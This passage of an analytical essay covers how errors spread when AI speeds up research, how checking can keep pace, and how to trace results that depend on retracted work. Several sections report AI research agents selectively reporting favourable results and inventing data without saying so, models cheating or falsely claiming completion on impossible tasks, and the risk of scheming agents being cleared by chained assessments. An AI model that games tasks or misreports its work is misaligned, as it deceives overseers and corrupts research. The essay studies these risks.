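The damage depends only on the product of the growth rate and the delay, so a fourfold increase in the growth rate does no extra damage if the delay also falls fourfold.

The 400 figure depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The Aβ*56 finding probably had no more than a few dozen essential dependents after 16 years. Fifty would imply a growth rate of about 0.24 a year, which would reduce the 400 in the table to 17 and the 3.5 to 1. The formula also assumes that growth never stops, whereas real papers fall out of use. But even at the lower rate, each error gains many more dependents if research speeds up while the delay stays the same.

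### Cheap papers and expensive checks

Automated systems already write papers faster than reviewers can read them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for about $15 each, and that another, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At that pace, FARS alone would write about 3,800 a year. Many of these papers may not be worth building on, but someone has to look at them to find out.

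You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, describe the shortage of checking with a formula. If *R* claims arrive each year, a decisive check takes *C* hours, and checkers have *B* hours between them, then

*p* = *B* / (*R* × *C*),

or 1 if they have time to spare. *C* also depends on how much a check settles. On a scale where a conclusive check scores 1, a ten-hour check that scores 0.25 counts as 40 hours. A long proof can therefore be cheaper to check, in this sense, than a quick but noisy experiment.

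In the same model, authors also become less careful when checks are rare. They want high scores from reviewers and divide their time between careful work and polish. Suppose the first hour of careful work adds 0.6 points to a paper's score, while an hour of polish adds 0.8 points, but only if nobody checks the paper. When the chance of a check, *p*, is 0.3, the hour of polish adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points on average, so authors still have reason to do some careful work. When *p* is 0.1, polish adds 0.72 points on average, and an author who cares only about the score does no careful work at all. The error rate would then rise as checks became rarer. Most researchers also care about being right, so they would change less abruptly. An AI system trained to write papers that reviewers like might behave more like the author in the model.

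How much checking can speed up depends on the field. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of proposing a hypothesis to approach zero while physical tests remain slow and expensive. Computers can predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but confirming each prediction still requires making the material in a laboratory. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Clinical trials also need volunteers, and fewer people are eligible when a treatment is tailored to a small group of patients. Simulations can weed out some bad ideas, but they simplify reality, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's flaws.

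Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect uneven progress, with faster advances in fields where computers can verify results. A drug trial that takes three years will still take about three years even if AI proposes four times as many drugs. Fields like medicine are closer to the second row of the table, and mathematics could be closer to the last.

### What goes wrong in AI-run research

The 10% error rate in the first calculation is a guess. Tests of AI research systems have shown more about what kinds of mistakes the systems make than about how often their conclusions are wrong.

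*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out a machine learning project from start to finish. The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. Each system had to develop a method for deciding whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as containing exactly three triangles.

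One possible fault was using the test answers during training. To detect this, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the answers at random. With 20% reversed, a method that has not seen the answers should score at most about 80%, so a much higher score would show that it had seen them. They found that neither system had looked at the test data, but both sometimes invented their own data or used only part of the data supplied, and the finished papers did not disclose this.

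The researchers also found no sign that the systems deliberately chose the measure of success that made their methods look best, although the order in which the instructions listed the measures could affect the choice. When the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, they tended to choose either the first few on the list or the easier ones, on which earlier methods had scored well.

The clearest fault was how the systems decided which experiments to report. Both favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the results on the training or validation data were weak. This can make a method seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a system tries 20 variants of a method, all truly 80% accurate, on a test of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, luck alone will raise the best score to about 82.4%. Psychologists who measured several outcomes and reported the one that worked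 made the same mistake.

These faults are hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether projects contained them. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, hardly better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the project's logs and code.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems for *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Only one of these nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates agents based on language models.

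Newer models make far fewer mistakes on well-defined problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. The error rate therefore ranged from 2% to 58%.

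If 50 calculations each rely on the one before and each has a 2% chance of introducing an error, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through to the later ones before anyone else had built on the result.

The physics problems all had definite answers, and models can behave much worse when a task has no solution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the models' developers on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. A model that is very good at calculation can still behave this way. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done poor work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

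### Checkers with the same blind spots

A check is most useful when the checker is unlikely to make the same mistake as the researcher. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that automated research could lose this independence, because the same model, or several models trained on similar data, might propose a hypothesis, analyse the experiment and judge the conclusion. Having AI repeat the study would then not be an independent test. Flawed results could also enter the data used to train later models, as retracted papers already do.

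Jeannot assumes that errors in human research are mostly unrelated to one another. The ego depletion literature shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, but shared blind spots could still make automated checking much less effective than it seems.

Suppose an AI checker catches 70% of errors. If a second check were independent of the first, the two together would miss only 9%. But if the checker can never detect 15% of errors, and catches about 82% of the rest each time, two checks would miss nearly 18%, and even a hundred would miss 15%.

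Most of the damage would come from errors that AI cannot detect. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a field where research runs four times as fast, AI finds 85% of errors after nine months, but the 15% it cannot detect last three years. The average error then gains about 63 dependents, nearly all of them from that 15%. Faster or cheaper checks would not catch those errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, the figure Kuhle cites, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

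Using models from different companies does not eliminate shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

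Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. These cases are hard to distinguish from real shared errors in the study's data, so its estimate of how many errors the best models share may be too high.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

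Those tests used multiple-choice questions, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment that was closer to reviewing. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

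Whether a model wrote a draft matters less when a program can check if the draft needs correcting. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. When a program confirmed that a correction was needed to follow the instructions, models accepted about 80% to 85% of corrections to their own drafts, roughly the same rate as models that had not written the drafts. The result does not cover style, argument or factual accuracy, for which no such program existed.

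### AI as a checker

Checking can grow along with output, because AI can check results too. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers matched the solutions once the experts had corrected them.

Astra's calculations cost about $2.33 each, so recalculating all 1,000 results in the invented field would cost about $2,300, less than a twentieth of what it cost to repeat one cancer biology experiment. If every result were a calculation like these, *p* could stay close to 1 however fast output grew. But Astra exposed the experts' errors by getting different answers, and a second copy of Astra might have repeated any mistake the first one made.

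Formal proof largely avoids this problem, because Lean's kernel checks proofs by fixed rules and does not learn from the same data as the model that wrote them. Producing formal proofs has also become much faster, as Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Someone still has to check the Lean statement, but that usually takes far less work than checking the whole argument.

Automatic tests play a similar role in other fields. Ding and colleagues describe FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. The method has led to new results in mathematics. The evaluator can catch errors the language model misses, but it tests only what its designers thought to measure.

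Most research papers also contain claims that no program can verify, and AI reviewers can help with some of these. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where an AI system reviewed papers alongside people. If the best reviewer in Litvak's test read every new paper, *p* would effectively be about 0.7, well above the 10% error rate. This assumes that the reviewer would find real errors as easily as planted ones and could trace them back to earlier papers.

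The case for optimism is therefore strong for proofs, programs and well-defined calculations, where AI makes both research and checking easier, but much weaker for laboratory findings and clinical trials. An AI reviewer can detect that a paper's statistics make no sense, but it cannot tell from a plausible paper whether the experiment would give the same result if repeated.

### The forecast of a 30,000-fold gap

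Mo (2026) warns in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, the slower rate gives about eight doublings, or a factor of 2⁸ = 256, and the faster rate gives 15, or a factor of 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

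If output outgrew checking by that much, *p* in the first calculation would fall from 30% to between 0.1% and 0.001%. But the length of the tasks an agent can complete does not measure how many results it produces. An agent that moves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks may write one long program instead of eight short ones. The long program may take longer to check than a short one, but not necessarily eight times as long. A formal proof can also take far longer to find than to check. On the other hand, output could grow faster than task length if people ran many more agents. The calculation could therefore be wrong in either direction.

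Mo also assumes that human capacity for verification stays constant, and leaves out verification by AI. The same progress that lets agents do longer research tasks should let them carry out longer checks. Suppose that output doubled every four months and checking every five. Over five years, output would double 15 times and checking 12 times, so the ratio of output to checking would grow only eightfold. That is far less than 30,000, but it would still reduce *p* from 30% to less than 4%, well below the assumed error rate, so even a modest lag would cause trouble if it lasted.

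Mo has a better argument about how people come to trust research. A human author can answer questions, and has a reputation to lose if the answers are false. An AI agent faces no such penalty, and its explanation may not describe how it actually reached the result. People checking a result often need the author's help, as the cancer replication team did for every experiment. With an AI author, they would have to get that information from the logs, which had not been released for most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined.

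### Alignment research

In most fields, a false result eventually causes a failure, such as a drug that does not work or a program that crashes. Alignment researchers may not get such a warning in time, because the failure they are trying to prevent could be the first clear sign that the research was wrong.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test, and some, which Carlsmith calls normal science, relies on experiments or mathematics. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting, has neither, so people can judge it only by thinking about it, and they have a much poorer record of agreeing. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, and suggests using the automated work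 to develop better ways of evaluating the third.

He also points out that mistakes in alignment research can do more harm than mistakes in research that makes AI more capable. Developers can try again after an error ruins a training run, but they may not get another chance if an error leads them to conclude that a dangerous system is safe. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay, argued that this difference may be impossible to remove, because developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by objective measures such as revenue but must rely on fallible human judgement to decide whether a system is aligned.

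Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, give the most detailed version of this concern. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If the assessment is favourable, developers use the new agents to help assess the generation after that. Each assessment therefore essentially depends on the one before it. If one wrongly clears a generation of agents, every later assessment relies on agents that nobody had good reason to trust.

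The argument holds even if the agents do not sabotage the research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so it tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

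A flaw can spread further if agents design the measures as well as the methods. Every later project that tries to score better on a flawed measure inherits the flaw. People have relied on flawed measures too, for example by judging sparse autoencoders on interpretability scores that untrained networks could match.

Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a new agent is safe, and that before reading them the developers thought it equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each study would always give a favourable result for a safe agent, and would do so a third of the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming is now about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there was a 10% chance beforehand that the theory was wrong.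 If it is wrong, the results would be favourable either way. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 1 in 11, and an eleventh study based on the same theory would barely change that.

There is also evidence that automated alignment research can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

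These results support Carlsmith's optimism about work that people can measure. The additional tests make it less likely that the agents had merely learned to raise a particular score. But people had already identified the ten problems and built tests for them. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about judgements for which no reliable test exists, such as whether good behaviour in experiments means that a much more capable system will behave well when it could cause serious harm.

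A mistake in that kind of judgement might go undetected until the system did something harmful. In the second calculation, where research runs four times as fast, each additional year before detection multiplies the number of unsound results by about seven. More agents doing the same research would make this worse unless some of them found a way to expose the mistake earlier.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could show how likely that is. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the right answers are known but the agents have not seen them. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. This would give a direct estimate of how many errors such checks catch, but only for the kinds of error the first team's agent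 could produce.

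## Tracing and withdrawing what depends on a failed result

After a result fails, someone has to find the later results that relied on it and decide which are still valid. *Invalidation*, a method computer scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, does this systematically by marking every result that has lost its support and removing a mark only after someone rechecks the result. The method is hard to apply to published research because it requires a record of what each result depends on, which few papers provide.

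### Following the arrows forward

The record must also show which supports are alternatives. For the six-point graph, in which a faulty laboratory test led to a faulty drug dose, it would look like this:

| Result | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A: laboratory test for a protein | Its own evidence |
| B: patients have too much of the protein | A |
| C: genetic study | Its own evidence |
| D: drug dose | B |
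| E: the protein plays a part in the disease | B or C |
| F: treatment guideline | D |

When a result fails, the procedure has four steps:

1. Mark the failed result.
2. Follow the arrows forward to the results that build on it, examining each one only after everything it builds on.
3. If a result has another sufficient line of support with nothing marked in it, leave the result alone. Otherwise, mark it as unsupported and add it to a queue for rechecking.
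4. Follow the arrows from each newly marked result in the same way until none are left.

If A fails, B, D and F receive marks and join the queue, while E keeps its support from C.

The order in step 2 prevents the program from keeping a result that has lost its support. If the genetic study had also used the faulty test, C would need A too. A program that examined E before C would then leave E unmarked because C was not yet marked, although E would have no support left.

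People should recheck the earliest results in the queue first. If a sound test finds the same protein levels in patients, B regains its support, and so do D and F. If it finds normal levels, nobody needs to examine the dose calculation. One new study could settle all three results. Until then, a mark means only that a result is waiting for a recheck. In the model by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, by contrast, marks are permanent.

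### Truth maintenance systems

The method comes from work on AI programs that reason from assumptions they may later have to drop. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each statement with the reasons for accepting it. A statement is "in" while at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise. When an assumption goes out, the program checks the statements that relied on it and drops those that no other reason supports. Earlier programs that reached a contradiction typically undid their latest steps one by one, including steps unrelated to it.

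Doyle also had to deal with statements that support each other. If the only remaining reason for P is Q, and the only remaining reason for Q is P, a program that checks only whether each statement has a reason would keep both. Doyle's program accepts a statement only if its reasons trace back to something outside the loop. Two literature reviews can create the same problem by citing each other for a claim.

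Johan de Kleer took another approach in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). For each statement, his system stores the smallest sets of starting assumptions that can support it. In the six-point graph, F would have the set {A}, while E would have {A} and {C}. If A fails, the system deletes every set that contains A, which leaves F with no sets and E with {C}. It does not need to follow arrows, because the sets already include indirect dependence. But the number of sets can grow very quickly. A conclusion that needs ten steps, each with two alternative supports, can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

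Both systems receive a report of every inference as the reasoning program makes it. For a scientific paper, someone would have to reconstruct the inferences afterwards.

### Marking retracted papers

Published science has made the most progress on the first step, marking the failed result. In September 2023, publishers had registered just under 14,000 retractions with Crossref, which maintains identifiers for scholarly papers, while Retraction Watch had collected about 43,000, according to Science Editor (2024). Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database that month and made it free to use. The database gives the date and reasons for each retraction, and Retraction Watch updates it every working day, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation. It has no field for which of a paper's findings failed or what later work used them.

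Registers still differ on which papers they list as retracted. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), an analysis by a private research group, found 1,798 papers that Retraction Watch listed as retracted but Crossref's records did not, and 20,458 that were listed only in Crossref's records. The analysis also cites a comparison of eleven sources by Salami, McCumber and Schneider, in which only 41 of 83,317 items appeared as retracted in all eleven. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since a medical index would not normally list a physics paper.

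In 2024 the US standards body NISO published voluntary recommendations for marking retractions consistently. It advised publishers to add "RETRACTED" to the start of the paper's title, give the retraction notice its own identifier, link the notice to the paper and pass the information on to databases. Tesseract Academy found that about 26% of retraction records in Crossref used the same identifier for the notice and the paper, but many of these records probably predate the recommendations.

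A retraction notice may not even appear on an earlier version of the same paper. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* (Avissar-Whiting, 2022) found 30 retracted journal articles that had first appeared on one of three preprint servers. Only 11 of the preprints carried a clear notice of the retraction.

Journals are also slow to retract papers, typically doing so about 2.4 years after publication, according to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news story about a report by the US National Academies. Nobody knows how much of that time passes after a journal learns of the problem, because journals rarely disclose when they found out. The report recommends that journals disclose this date and that editors usually finish reviewing a complaint within 12 weeks.

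### Warning people who cited a retracted paper

Zotero and EndNote, which store papers and format references, check users' libraries against Retraction Watch data and alert them to retracted papers. Er-Reguyeg, in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, found that these alerts would have identified every retracted article in the study, even if the website that supplied the article had not labelled it as retracted. This shows that the data were complete for that sample, but not that authors notice the alerts or act on them. The alerts also cover only papers in the user's library, so they cannot warn someone who learned of a retracted finding from a review.

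The largest test of direct warnings was RetractoBot, a randomised trial that DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre describe in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. The team randomly divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups. For one group only, a program emailed researchers who had cited the papers, delivering 246,749 emails in early 2024. The team waited three months, so that articles already in press could appear, and then counted new citations for a year.

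The emails did not significantly change the average citation rate, which differed by −0.007 between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not previously known about any of the retractions, although the responses amounted to only about 6% of the emails. One likely explanation for the null result is that most new citations came from researchers who had never cited the paper before and so received no email. The trial measured only future citations, whereas invalidation requires people to recheck work they have already published.

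Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested whether warnings lead to such rechecks. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Two researchers independently judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 publications (51%), 39 of them substantially. That share is much larger than the 20.6% of meta-analyses that changed in the study by Xu and colleagues. But the 51% figure rests on judgement instead of recalculation, counts whole publications rather than individual meta-analyses, and comes from one research group's trials.

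The team then emailed authors about 86 of the publications. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but it did not lead to more corrections. Copying in the journal's editor made no clear difference to replies or corrections. After a year, only nine publications had been corrected. Authors were no more likely to act when the retracted trials mattered to their findings.

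### Papers that cite retracted work

Guillaume Cabanac's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector* searches the reference lists of published papers for retracted work. By February 2026 it had found 1.12 million papers that cited about 12,000 annulled studies, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026). In one case, Springer Nature retracted a chapter on lung cancer two months after publication because it cited 64 studies that journals had retracted or attached warnings to. The chapter's authors disagreed. A 2012 paper topped Cabanac's list, with 33 of its 51 references retracted, Pesquisa FAPESP reported. The paper's author, Ali Nazari, had written 32 of those 33.

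Such extreme cases are rare. In an earlier count of 764,000 papers, described in The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*, about 5,000 (less than 1%) had five or more retracted references. Cabanac wants researchers and publishers to be more willing to retract papers that rely on retracted work. A reader of the Times Higher Education article objected that the decision should depend on how a paper uses the retracted work, not on the citation alone.

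The objection is correct, but addressing it would require someone to read each paper. At an hour per paper, 1.12 million papers would take about 620 years of full-time work. The detector is useful for deciding which papers to read first, and those with many retracted references are an obvious place to start.

### Why citations are a poor dependency record

A citation index can help trace which papers depend on a failed result, but most citations may not indicate dependence. The 1,330 retracted trials in the study by Xu and colleagues had 82,398 citations. Only 847 systematic reviews had pooled the trials' data, a number equal to about 1% of the citations. Although other citing papers may have depended on the trials in different ways, a program that marked every citing paper as unsupported would mostly raise false alarms.

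Citations also miss a paper's dependence on a result when the paper cites only a review that reports it. Even a correct citation doesn't show which finding the paper used or whether another source would have been enough. If paper E cites papers B and C, a citation index records the same two links whether E needs both or only one.

Lawyers have had a better system for tracing citations since 1873, when Frank Shepard began selling printed labels that listed the later cases citing an earlier one. According to Tesseract Academy, letter codes on the labels showed whether a later court had overruled, criticised or applied the case. Lawyers pay for this service because citing an overturned case can be malpractice, while researchers face no similar penalty for citing a retracted paper.

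Lean's `#print axioms` command gives a more exact record, because its list includes indirect dependence, as de Kleer's sets do. If someone changes a lemma, Lean rechecks the files that import it and reports any proof that no longer works.

Software package registries come close to this. Programmers share code in packages, and each package lists the others it needs and the acceptable versions. When someone reports a security flaw, a command such as `npm audit` finds the affected packages in a project, including those installed only because another package needs them. Some registries also let authors "yank" a faulty version, so that new projects avoid it while existing ones can still obtain it. Audit commands raise false alarms too, because a program may never run the faulty part of a package.

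Lean files and software projects have good dependency records mainly because the code does not work without them. A program usually crashes if a package is missing, and Lean rejects a proof that uses an unknown lemma. A paper that omits a citation still reads normally, so authors have less reason to keep a complete record. Papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis were an exception, because they had to state the assumption.

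### Passing trust through a claim graph

Several proposals from 2026 would create better records for research. The most developed is *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which presents a working system. A language model picks out up to 16 short passages from a paper, labels each as a hypothesis, method, result or similar, and draws arrows between them. AI agents then search the web and score each passage on six measures, including the strength of its evidence. A low score for one passage reduces trust in the passages that build on it. People can watch the agents and help when they get stuck, for example at a paywall.

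The team tested the system on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that people had already rated good, neutral or bad. After tuning, it gave a good paper a higher score than a bad one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It will probably do worse on new papers, because the team tuned it on the same 104. The team also didn't compare it with a simpler method.

The test also did not measure whether the arrows were right. An automatic check rejected 2.6% of the graphs for faults such as unknown labels and loops, but a graph can still pass if the model draws an arrow between two unrelated passages.

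Combining trust from several sources is a further difficulty. The system can, among other options, take the lowest value or the average. Suppose that trust in B is 0 and trust in C is 1, and ignore everything else that affects the score. If either is enough to support E, trust in E should be 1, and if E needs both, it should be 0. The lowest value is 0 in both cases, and the average is 0.5 in both. The system does give a paper credit for redundant arguments in its overall score, but to decide whether E is still supported, it would need information on whether B and C are alternatives.

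*Plato's Cave* covers one paper at a time and leaves claims that rest on several papers to future work, so it cannot yet trace how a failure in one paper affects another. Each paper costs about 15 cents and takes about 65 minutes, so neither money nor time would be the main obstacle to extending it.

### A shared record of checks

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose recording checks instead of dependencies between results. Researchers often test a lemma or run someone's code while reading a paper, but keep what they learn to themselves. Under this proposal, researchers would attach each check and its evidence to a specific claim and version of the paper. They would also state the check's depth on an eight-level scale, from a note on relevance to independent replication and successful use in later work. To keep their judgements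 independent, they would record them before seeing anyone else's.

Such a record could shorten the queue after a failure. If B lost its support, people could see whether anyone had already measured the protein with a different test. Zong and Zhang also suggest a formula for deciding what to check next. It multiplies several factors, including how uncertain a claim is, how much depends on whether it is true and how little attention it has received, then divides the product by the expected cost of the check.

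Errors in identifying dependencies would distort these priorities. Suppose two claims differ only in how many results depend on them and how long they take to check. The first has 40 dependents and takes eight hours to check, for a score of 40/8 = 5. The second has two dependents and takes one hour, for a score of 2. If an AI system has mistaken 30 background citations for dependents of the first claim, that claim's true score is only 10/8 = 1.25, and people should check the second claim first.

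Nobody has tested the proposal, and it relies on researchers to write up checks they now keep private. Zong and Zhang would encourage this by making checks citable and giving more credit for deeper ones. They acknowledge that people could flood the system with low-value papers, and that even the label "unverified" might make such papers seem more legitimate.

### Decision gates

*Managing Verification Debt* proposes recording a single research project as a diagram that connects its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The diagram would also show who or what contributed each item and whether anyone had checked it. AI could draft the diagram, but people would have to correct it. If a test contradicted an assumption, every claim that relied on it would go back for review.

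The project would also have *decision gates*, points where it cannot continue until someone has checked the claims that the next stage needs. The person in charge can let it continue before then by explicitly accepting the remaining verification debt. Ideas can stay unchecked between gates as long as nobody treats them as established. Such a gate would have required the committee that wrote guideline F to check the laboratory test or state that it was relying on an unchecked one.

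This safeguard fails if the diagram is incomplete. If an AI system left out the arrow from the test to the finding about patients, the gate could open even though nobody had looked at the test. *Managing Verification Debt* also warns that a polished diagram may make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. The proposal is untested, and the paper suggests comparing it with ordinary AI-assisted work and measuring how many errors people catch and how much time the diagrams take to maintain.

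### Wrong arrows and false alarms

Small error rates in a dependency graph add up over several steps. Suppose AI finds 90% of real dependencies. To trace the failure of A to F, it must find all three arrows on the path, and the probability of that is 0.9³, or about 73%. It would therefore miss the guideline at F more than a quarter of the time.

False arrows make the queue longer. Suppose each result has two real dependents and AI adds a false one. Within three steps of a failed result there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 real dependents, but the program would mark 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 results, so 64% of the marks would be wrong. If people confirmed each dependence before the program followed the next arrows, they would check only 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 results. But warnings would take longer to reach distant dependents, which may include treatment guidelines.

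The original flag can also be wrong. Tesseract Academy found that OpenAlex, a widely used open index of research, labels about 95% of retraction notices as retracted papers. A program that relied on those labels would mark any paper that cites a notice, including papers that cite it to warn readers about the retraction. Feet of Clay could spread mistakes in a similar way, because it also flags papers for citing work that Cabanac's other detectors have marked as suspicious. Its website includes a request for people to confirm real problems on PubPeer.

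A false alarm does much less harm if marks are easy to reverse. Tesseract Academy's proposed format for retraction data requires every warning to name the claim it came from, so if someone withdrew a false alarm about A, a program could remove the marks on B, D and F at once. The program could not undo retractions that journals had issued in the meantime, so marking a result automatically is much safer than retracting it automatically.

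Avenell and colleagues recommend marking publications that cite retracted work this way until the authors resolve the concerns. The mark would warn readers immediately without declaring the conclusions false. But only nine publications in their trial were corrected within a year, so many marks would probably remain for a long time unless someone other than the authors rechecked the publications.
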